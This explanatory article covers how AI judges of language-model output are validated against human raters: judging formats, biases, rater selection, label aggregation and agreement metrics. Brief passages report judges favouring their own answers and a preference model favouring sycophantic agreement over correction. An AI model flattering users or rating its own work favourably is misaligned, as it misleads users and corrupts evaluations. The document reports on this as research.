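# Agreement between AI judges and human raters

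## What an AI judge is and what it is checked against

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to rate, compare or label text, usually answers written by other language models. Researchers adopted the method because much of what chatbots write has no answer key. A program can grade a multiple-choice test but can't tell whether a travel blog post is any good, and paying people to read thousands of posts is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They also made the claim that most later users rely on, that a strong model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Tests of that claim always have people and a model judge the same answers, then compare their verdicts.

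### Judging formats

In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains a question, two answers labelled A and B, and an instruction to pick the better answer or declare a tie. The version by Zheng and colleagues lists the qualities to weigh (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail) and requires a short explanation, followed by a last line with the letter A, B or C, where C means a tie. In one of their cases, a user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A repeats itself about the money supply, while Assistant B writes tidy paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the OpenAI model acting as judge, criticised A's answer as repetitive, described B's as "relevant and accurate", and chose B.

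Most people would also pick B, and that verdict is defensible. But the word "accurate" is wrong, because B's paragraph on interest rates has bond purchases pushing mortgage rates up. Central bank purchases raise bond prices, which pushes rates down.

In the single-score format, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. Given only B's answer, it might write a sentence about the answer's clear structure followed by "Rating: 8". Single scores require fewer judgments when there are many models to compare, since ten models give 45 pairs per question but only ten answers to score. But Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss a small difference between two answers and may shift if the judge model changes.

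The third format is a yes-or-no check against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a prompt that Lubos and colleagues used to check software requirements with Meta's Llama 2. The prompt names and defines one quality, supplies a project description and a requirement, and allows only "yes" or "no" as the result, followed by an explanation and an improved version of the requirement. If the quality is "unambiguous" and the requirement is "the page shall load quickly", the result should be "no", with a rewrite that gives a time in seconds. Longer rubrics repeat this for each criterion and add up the results. A rubric for the bond question might include "gives three examples" (yes for B) and "gets the direction of interest rates right" (no for B). The second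 criterion would catch B's error, but only if the rubric's writer thought to include it.

Any of these prompts can also include a reference answer. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when they had it solve each problem separately first and added its solution to the judging prompt.

### What people use the verdicts for

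One use of AI judges is in training chatbots. Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two answers. Each pick is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to predict which answers people would pick. Developers then adjust the chatbot to make answers with a high predicted reward more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback works the same way, except that an AI judge supplies the labels.

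In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a model a text and two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2, and recorded the probability it assigned to each number as its output. The order of the candidates affected those probabilities, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a summary gets 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, its label is 0.6, which preserves how strongly the judge preferred it. They trained the reward model on these fractional labels. In a variant without a reward model, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and they used the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

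Human evaluators then preferred summaries from the AI-feedback model to those from a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback model. When they compared the two feedback models directly, they preferred each equally often. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

They also checked the labels by counting how often the judge's pick matched the human's. For summaries they kept only pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident, which probably leaves out the pairs where a judge would do worst. Checking the labels matters because they determine what the chatbot learns. If a judge is slightly biased towards long answers, that bias will affect thousands of labels, and training will push the chatbot towards longer answers.

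The other use is evaluation, in which a judge scores finished models so that researchers can rank them or report that a new one beats an old one. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used an AI judge. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation, yet only 16% of that year's papers reported checking a judge against people. The survey used language models to read the papers, and on a sample of 90, the model matched human annotators 88.9% of the time on whether a paper contained such a check. Without a check, researchers can miss a judge's bias toward one model's style. Random errors average out over many items, but this bias does not, so a larger test can make a wrong ranking look more certain.

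### The check, step by step

A validation study starts with a set of items to judge, such as single answers or pairs of answers to the same question. They should resemble the material that the judge will face later. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including roleplay and coding, and collected answers from six models. Anyone who adjusts the judge's prompt also needs a separate set of items for testing, because agreement on the items that shaped the prompt will tend to overstate how well the judge does. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 model outputs, balanced by factuality, model and language, and revised the prompt until the judge followed those labels more closely. It also labelled a separate sample of 108 for testing.

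Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, and had each judge at least 20 questions. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* used labels made by its own authors. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports a median of two human evaluators per study. Researchers use the raters' verdicts, either singly or combined (by majority vote, for example), as the reference label against which they score the AI judge.

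The raters need to know what they are rating. Baltes and colleagues describe a procedure in which two or three experts go through a first batch together and write down decision rules as they argue. They then rate each new batch independently, measure their agreement, meet to discuss disagreements and revise the rules. Once agreement has stayed at a target level for two or three batches, one rater can continue alone.

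All of this has to happen before the raters see the judge's verdicts, and preferably with the names of the models that wrote the answers hidden. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowd workers labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some unaided and others with a language model's suggested labels on the screen. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but the workers adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed. When the researchers graded the language models against these assisted labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

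Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed raters GPT-4's judgment in cases where it differed from their own. The raters were willing to change their choice in 34% of those cases. Some of those changes may have been corrections, but a rater who has seen the verdict no longer supplies independent evidence about it. The same problem weakens a form of expert involvement listed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, in which experts review a sample of the judge's outputs.

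Then the researcher runs the judge on the same items, with the same criteria. Several known tendencies can distort the result at this point.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, usually first. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by swapping the order of nearly identical answers. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in 23.8%. The usual precaution is to run both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

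Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers whether or not they are better. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for it by padding 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list they already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each favoured the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with only 8.7% for GPT-4.

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, but they had too little data to establish that the effect was real. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later work tied the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to which model family wrote it.

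These measurements are of 2023 models, and the sizes of the biases will differ for current ones. Running the judge several times on the same item will not reveal any of the three biases, because a biased judge can be perfectly consistent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

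The last step is to compare the judge's labels with the reference labels. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they match, and other measures correct for matches that occur by chance. Researchers usually report the result beside human–human agreement, which is how often the raters agree with each other. It is also useful to check whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than the raters. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, two judges that rated fluency were both stricter than the human annotators, by an amount that varied with the language. The paper also used the comparison to choose a judge for checking faithfulness to the input data. Of the models tried, Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels but cost too much to run on everything, and the paper found the best balance of agreement and cost in Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot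 AI.

### Agreement and correctness

If the judge agrees with the raters as often as they agree with each other, the researcher can say that it is a fair substitute for these raters on similar items. This agreement doesn't show that the judge or the raters are right, because none of the steps above involves finding out the correct answer.

An AI judge and human raters can agree on ratings that don't reflect factual knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's outputs. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better. GPT-4's ratings as judge showed the same trends. A validation study would have counted this agreement in the judge's favor, but training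 on 100,000 ChatGPT outputs had brought no improvement on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge with known answers.

Gudibande and colleagues give a clear example of the failure. The question is how actor-critic methods improve over REINFORCE, two families of training algorithm. ChatGPT's reply is mostly correct. The imitator's reply has the same structure, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but it is "completely inaccurate". Among other errors, it claims that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. A critic is a component that estimates how good a situation is, and standard REINFORCE doesn't have one. A crowd worker who has never studied the subject can judge the replies only by their structure.

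People and models can also share a weakness. Baltes and colleagues cite evidence that both shift towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 266 misconceptions and compared a reply that corrected the user and explained why with one that persuasively agreed. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned from a mix of human and AI preference labels, favoured the agreeing reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access tended to pick the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A judge that matched those workers exactly would repeat their mistakes in its preference labels.

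Adding a second AI judge is a weak remedy for the first one's errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, individual AI judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

Disagreement is also ambiguous. Measured agreement falls if an economist marks down the answer about mortgage rates and the judge does not, and it falls by the same amount if a careless rater misses an error that the judge caught. Telling the two cases apart requires a standard from outside the comparison, such as the test with known answers that Gudibande and colleagues used. Where no such test exists, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* ranks studies in which experts write or annotate a reference standard as strongest, ahead of those in which experts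 only score the same outputs as the judge. Experts can get the standard wrong too, but producing one requires them to work out what the answer should be.

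## Choosing the people whose ratings count

An economist would probably mark down an answer for wrongly claiming that Federal Reserve bond purchases push mortgage rates up, while a crowd worker might like its tidy paragraphs. An AI judge that chose this answer would be wrong if the study used the economist's verdict as its reference label, but right if it used the crowd worker's. The choice of raters therefore partly determines how accurate the judge appears.

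### Who the raters can be

Crowd workers do small paid tasks through an online platform. They are reasonable judges of what a general reader finds clear or pleasant, but poor judges of whether a specialised answer is correct. Some also click through without reading. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers for a dataset called Community Alignment. They used a training phase, attention tests and human audits of raters' written reasons for their choices to catch careless work.

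An attention test won't catch a worker who pastes every item into a chatbot, because the chatbot can answer the test too. In a validation study, this would probably inflate measured agreement, just as showing raters a model's suggested labels does. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys researchers on what made them suspect chatbot use and how reliable they found detection tools.

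Trained raters work from written guidelines and practise on shared examples until they apply the guidelines the same way. They are the right people to ask whether an answer meets a definition, such as "gives a source for every figure". But two raters who have spent a week settling what counts as "helpful" will agree partly because they now share a definition, which users may not share. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) instead gave their 1,500 participants no guideline on what makes a response good, because they wanted the participants' own opinions.

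Domain experts are the authority on whether the content is right, though they often disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web addresses they assessed. Panels of physicians also disagree. Expertise is narrow, too. A cardiologist can tell whether medical advice is correct but may misjudge whether a frightened patient will understand it, and a poet may want something from a poem that most readers don't.

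End users know whether an answer did what they needed, but usually can't check its facts. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences can run against their own interests, for instance when they want a chatbot to act human despite evidence of harm. Asking users in the abstract what they value is also unreliable. Before chatting, the participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, but those ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular model.

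The people who wrote a policy or rubric know what they meant by it, but there are few of them. They often belong to the team that wrote the judge's prompt, so they may rate a borderline item in line with the prompt for reasons that no outsider would share.

Developers, domain experts and lay users all tend to change their criteria as they rate. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift and describes developers who kept revising their criteria because reading the model's outputs showed them what they cared about. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same behaviour in domain experts and lay users. It leaves open whether the new criteria were better or just reactions to the particular outputs on the screen, since some earlier concerns faded once people saw actual outputs. Either way, early and late labels may follow different standards. Raters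 can deal with this by rating the early outputs again, as teachers do with the first scripts they grade.

### What to make of disagreement

When two of five raters dissent on an answer, one view is that the two made a mistake. This view assumes that the answer has a single right verdict and that raters err independently. Under those assumptions, if each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, rejects this view as a general rule but accepts it for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird.

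Raters' errors are often not independent. If fake references sway most readers, a bigger panel only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Some comparisons also have no single right verdict. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same chatbot answers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report that more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and that pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. The sources of disagreement that *Diverging Preferences* identifies include answer length, formatting, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request.

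Someone who treats disagreement as noise can reply that a split vote doesn't prove there are two good answers. People disagree about whether bond purchases raise mortgage rates, and one side is wrong. Better instructions also remove some of the variation. Raters who disagree about how long an answer should be will mostly agree if the rubric asks for one paragraph.

The opposing view is that disagreement is information and researchers should keep it. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as distinct from mistakes caused by inattention. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right. Xu and colleagues give an example from a task that people once considered objective, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence was that technological advances generally come in waves, and the second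 that advances in electronics come in waves. Of 100 annotators, 82 decided that the second followed from the first, 17 that it neither followed nor conflicted, and one that it contradicted the first. The split came from different readings of how electronics relates to "technological advances", so the 17 were probably not careless.

Plank argues for keeping this variation mainly because models can learn from it and evaluations that ignore it are misleading. Xu and colleagues go further and call it a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. They think the data should include the variety of human values whether or not that improves a score.

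A practical objection to keeping every rating is that this also keeps errors such as misclicks. Xu and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably separate error from real differences in judgment, though asking raters for written reasons helps. They also acknowledge the extra cost. Another objection is that a chatbot must either answer a request or refuse it, even when raters are split. Xu and colleagues respond by comparing this to courts, where judges issue one binding ruling by majority and record the dissents. This approach preserves the minority's reasons but doesn't settle whose ratings should count.

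The remaining view is that whoever owns a rule should decide whether an answer complies with it. If a company wants to know whether an answer breaks its policy on medical advice, the people who wrote the policy should judge, because they are accountable for it and the question isn't whether crowd workers like the answer. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) bases its reference labels on this principle. Its test set has 49 cases, each a prompt and a response with yes-or-no labels for whether the response complies with a regulatory criterion. The patterns of violation come from sources such as decisions of the French data protection authority and the European Commission's draft transparency guidelines.

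But some of those 49 cases are deliberately ambiguous, so a person still had to decide how the rule applies to them. An owner may also prefer a lenient reading of its own rule. And an owner's authority over what a rule means doesn't make the rule a good one, which is why *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI judges, includes questions about what the criteria miss and whose values they embed. The defence is that a published rule with a named owner gives critics somebody to argue with, which they would lack if the standard came from an anonymous majority.

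Much of this dispute goes away if raters are chosen separately for each criterion. "Gets the direction of interest rates right" has a correct answer, which an economist should settle. "Reads well" has no correct answer, so the result to report is how readers' opinions divide. "Does not recommend particular investments" is a rule, and its owner can decide whether "consider an index fund" breaks it. One overall rating from one pool of people mixes these criteria together. Rules about things like offensive comments are harder, because the owner has to choose whose sense of offence the rule should follow.

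### Combining the verdicts

Most studies reduce the ratings for each item to a single label. How they do this matters most when raters disagree, such as when three of five prefer answer A and two prefer B.

| Method | Resulting label | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | How close the vote was and who dissented |
| Strict consensus | None, because the item leaves the test | The contested item itself |
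| Adjudication | Whatever a further person decides | The original votes, unless someone records them |
| Whole distribution | 60% A, 40% B | Who voted which way |
| Jury of named composition | Depends on who has seats | The views of people without a seat |

Keeping only the items on which all raters agree can remove most of the material. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments, each labelled for emotion by three to five people. All the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments. A judge that scores well on those comments has been tested only on easy cases.

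Adjudication makes contested items usable by settling them through a senior rater or a discussion. It suits questions with a right answer, where the adjudicator can look something up. On a question of taste, it just settles the disagreement according to one person's taste.

Keeping the whole distribution of ratings loses less information, but it needs several raters per item and a judge whose output can be compared with a spread of opinion. Running a model many times doesn't produce such a judge. Inoshita and colleagues collected 40 responses per text from each of four language models and found that variation in the models' answers correlated only weakly with disagreement among people, at 0.20 to 0.24. A smaller model trained on the human labels reached 0.47.

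If people divide 60 to 40 on every item in a test, a judge that always sides with the majority scores 100% against the majority label and 60% against individual raters, the highest possible score for a judge that gives one verdict per item. A judge that imitates the public by randomly picking the majority's answer 60% of the time and the minority's answer 40% of the time scores 60% against the majority label and 52% against individual raters (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The judge that always sides with the majority scores higher on both measures, even though the random judge reproduces the division of opinion more faithfully.

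The 60 to 40 figure also doesn't show whether the 40 are the same people each time. They could be different people on each item, so that everyone is in the minority now and then, or the same people on every item, because they belong to a group that sees these questions differently. In the second case, the judge always agrees with 60 of the raters and never with the other 40, and the study still reports 100% agreement with the majority label and 60% with individuals. Adding more items, or more raters in the same proportions, won't reveal this. The finished reference labels would be the same if the 40 had not taken part.

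Real cases are milder and harder to notice. If a group makes up 15% of the raters and disagrees with everyone else on a fifth of the items, a judge that follows the majority still agrees with individual raters 97% of the time on average. But it never agrees with the group's members on the items where they differ from the majority.

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to make such choices explicit. They train a model on each annotator's individual labels so that it can predict how that person would rate a new comment. The user then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women split evenly between White, Hispanic, Black, and Asian American or Pacific Islander jurors. The system draws annotators who match, predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median of the averages. It can also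 find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision.

When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxic comments, they gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the representation that a large existing dataset gave them, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times. This changed 14% of the classifications. However, a model predicts each juror's rating, and its average error was 0.62 on the toxicity scale, which is better than the 1.05 of a standard model trained on combined labels but still substantial. The method also gives power to whoever chooses the jurors, and Gordon and colleagues claim progress only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". A validation study can use the same idea without prediction by recruiting real people to a stated composition and publishing that composition.

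### One set of judges, two annotators

Even careful studies often rely on one or two human raters. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, examined claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made while citing YouTube videos as evidence. Three AI judges decided whether each video's transcript and description supported the claim. To validate the judges, two human annotators each labelled about 100 claims.

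| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

All three judges score higher against Annotator 2 than against Annotator 1. The annotators labelled different claims, so the gap doesn't show that they have different standards. It could come from the people, the claims or chance. On samples of this size, chance could easily produce Gemini's five-point difference but would seldom produce GPT-5.2's 12-point difference. Validation with a single annotator would have hidden the gap. A study with only Annotator 1's sample would have reported 82% for GPT-5.2, and one with only Annotator 2's would have reported 94%.

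Both annotators labelled 49 claims at the start, all within Annotator 1's sample, and agreed on 43 of them (87.8%). The released data include both sets of labels, so the authors could score each judge against each annotator on those 49 claims. This would separate differences between the annotators from differences between the claims they labelled. With only six disagreements, though, it wouldn't settle much.

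An AI judge's error count also depends on which human rater is treated as correct. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims as unsupported that Annotator 1 accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to the model applying the label "overstated" more strictly to borderline claims. A stricter annotator might have counted some of those 12 flags as correct.

### How preferences vary between people and places

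Two large projects measured how much ratings depend on who gives them. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited English-speaking crowd workers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics and rated up to four models' replies to each opening message on a sliding scale.

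The ranking of the models changed with the raters. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only ratings from participants in the United States counted. One of Meta's Llama models dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral gained seven among those in Africa. Some of this movement may be noise, since even random samples of 100 participants produced unstable rankings among the top ten. Rankings also changed with the topic. One small open model did well on controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything.

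Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, had each group pick its favourite by average rating, and measured how well the choice suited the rest of the population. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others disliked, and groups drawn only from men tended to leave everyone else worse off. In the American data, the choices of 100 white participants appeared to suit the population slightly better on average than those of a representative panel of 100, but they suited non-white participants less well. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the replies on the screen.

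The Community Alignment project began by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues showed each person 20 everyday requests in a local language, with four possible answers to each. The answers in most sets differed along one of two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. For example, one answer to someone grieving a loss might appeal to faith and another to the passage of time.

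In every country most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Much of the range of opinion therefore exists inside each country, so recruiting raters by country doesn't by itself ensure that a study covers it. The English answers of 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive end, where they matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores. The 41% is approximate because an AI judge classified the models' answers, with 80 to 91% accuracy on hand-labelled examples.

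Raters can only disagree about the answers they are shown. If both answers in a pair are secular, religious and secular raters may well choose the same one, and the study will record agreement that it would not have found with a different pair. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

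Both projects were designed to draw out disagreement. PRISM asked participants to raise controversial or personal subjects in most of their conversations, and the Community Alignment survey used answers written to differ in values. Raters will disagree less about whether a program runs or a date is correct. PRISM's sample still leans white, Western and educated, so it may miss differences that a broader sample would show.

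### What to record about the raters

Plank asks researchers to release every rater's individual labels, even if only for part of the data, along with whatever background information they can responsibly share. Later readers can then recompute the result using a different rule for combining the labels, or check whether the same people dissented each time. Checking for repeat dissenters requires a stable anonymous identifier for each rater, which Kirk and colleagues provided in PRISM. They also warn that attaching detailed profiles to sensitive conversations creates a privacy risk, so the right amount of detail depends on the material.

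A reader also needs to know which population the raters represent, how the researchers recruited, paid and trained them, what expertise and languages they had, and how many the quality checks removed. Where researchers expect raters' backgrounds to matter, they should deliberately recruit people from different backgrounds, as the DICES researchers did for their safety ratings. Developers of commercial models rarely publish these details. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the major developers virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

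Ties need to be recorded separately. Xu and colleagues distinguish raters who find two answers equally good from raters who strongly prefer opposite ones, and a forced choice between A and B makes these cases look the same. Recording each rater's uncertainty and reasons also helps tell them apart.

Finally, the record should include whether raters could see any model's verdict, what the rules were on using AI tools, how the researchers combined the ratings and who adjudicated. *LLJ Cards* adds a question about whether the criteria changed after the researchers had tuned the judge. If so, the record should also include the date of the change and the items that raters judged again, because labels from before and after the change may not measure the same thing.

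## Measuring agreement

Suppose a human rater reads 100 chatbot answers and flags those that break a rule against recommending particular investments. An AI judge checks the same answers, and its verdict matches the rater's on 90 of them. The raw agreement is the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of items, or 90%. It estimates how often a user would get the same verdict from the judge as from this rater.

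Very different judges can reach 90%, though. If the rater flagged only 10 answers, a judge that never flags anything also gets 90%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, answers a different question: how much better than luck is the agreement?

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the verdicts would match if the rater and the judge each flagged answers at their usual rate but chose them at random. If each flags 50 of the 100 answers and 45 of the flags fall on the same answers, they also both pass 45, so observed agreement is 90%. By chance, both would flag an answer 25% of the time and both would pass it 25% of the time, so expected agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which means that agreement rose above chance by 80% of the maximum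 possible amount.

Studies that report kappa are hard to compare with studies that report raw agreement, because the two statistics are on different scales. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median raw agreement of 0.83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. With two equally common verdicts, a raw agreement of 0.83 gives a kappa of 0.66, so the two groups of studies probably differ in more than the statistic they report.

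### When one verdict is rare

Suppose that the rater and the judge each flag 10 answers but share only 5 of them. They also agree on the 85 answers that neither flagged, so raw agreement is still 90%. But if each passes 90% of answers, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44, which is right because the judge missed half of what the rater flagged. For the judge that flags nothing, expected agreement is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

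A low kappa doesn't always mean that the judge is poor, because kappa also depends on how many answers the rater flags. In the balanced case above, the judge caught 90% of the answers that the rater flagged and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If the rater flags only 10 answers in a batch of 100, a judge with the same error rates catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Raw agreement is still 90%, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.59.

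Kappa can be negative even when raters usually agree, if they give almost every item the same score. This is called the kappa paradox, after work by Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which covers the extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of 28 summaries on one quality, although the ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of the summaries and never differed by more than a point. These figures could arise if one side gave the usual score to 26 summaries and the other gave it to 24, and they departed from it on different summaries. With so few unusual scores, I read the −0.11 as a sign that the sample can't test the raters, not as evidence that they disagree.

 

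Researchers who build deliberately lopsided test sets sometimes drop kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. With two possible verdicts, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the raw figure. It is 0.80 for all the judges described so far, including the one that flags nothing.

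The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula but calculates expected agreement differently. Gwet reasoned that raters agree by chance only on items where they guess, and that lopsided verdicts suggest most items were easy. With two possible verdicts, his expected agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the rater and the judge flag. If each flags 10 of 100 answers and they agree on 90, q is 0.1, expected agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. A version called AC2 gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales.

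AC1 avoids the paradox, but the judge that flags nothing gets the highest AC1 of the four, 0.89. Safety labels are often lopsided, so it is safer to report several measures, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does with Krippendorff's alpha (explained below), kappa and raw agreement.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall treat the rater's labels as correct and leave out answers that neither the judge nor the rater flagged. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that the rater also raised, which matters to people who have to act on those flags. Recall is the share of the rater's flags that the judge also raised, so it is useful when missed problems are a concern. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, the share of answers the rater passed that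 the judge also passed.

| | Balanced | Half overlap | Over-flagging | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags by rater / judge / both | 50 / 50 / 45 | 10 / 10 / 5 | 10 / 18 / 9 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 90% | 50% | 50% | undefined |
| Recall | 90% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
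| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 72% | 90% | 50% |

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for using that metric when the judge's job is to compare how often different models misbehave. Suppose a judge catches a share *t* of true violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of everything else. A model with a true violation rate of *x* will appear to have a rate of *tx* + *f*(1 − *x*). The apparent difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by *t* − *f*, known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

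In their example, 8.3% of 1,000 answers are violations. A sensitive judge catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable answers. A cautious judge catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The cautious judge scores higher on accuracy (90% against 85%), F1, and kappa (0.42 against 0.38, calculated from their counts), but lower on balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81).

The sensitive judge's advantage is smaller than it looks, because its false alarms add noise as well as shrinking the differences between models. If two models have true violation rates of 5% and 15%, the sensitive judge would report about 18% and 24%, and the cautious judge about 10% and 15%. Relative to the random variation in those counts, the two judges separate the models almost equally well. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75.2% of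 the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

They also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, but the truth is often unknown. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that explain discharge instructions to simulated hospital patients, with an AI judge checking each medical claim. Physicians reviewed 35 claims that the judge had called harmful, and their majority confirmed 17, a precision of 49%. In many of the other cases, the physicians saw the same flaw but did not consider it dangerous. The judge's labels determined which claims the physicians saw, so these figures can't be used to calculate recall.

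### Ties

In pairwise comparisons, raw agreement depends on how ties are counted. Suppose human raters compare 100 pairs of answers and declare 20 ties, while the judge always picks a winner. If the judge matches the raters on 72 of the 80 pairs where they picked one, raw agreement is 90% when ties are excluded and 72% when they count as disagreements.

- Dropping the ties gives 72 / 80, or 90%.
- Counting them as misses gives 72 / 100, or 72%.
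- Splitting them, with half credit for each, gives 82 / 100, or 82%.

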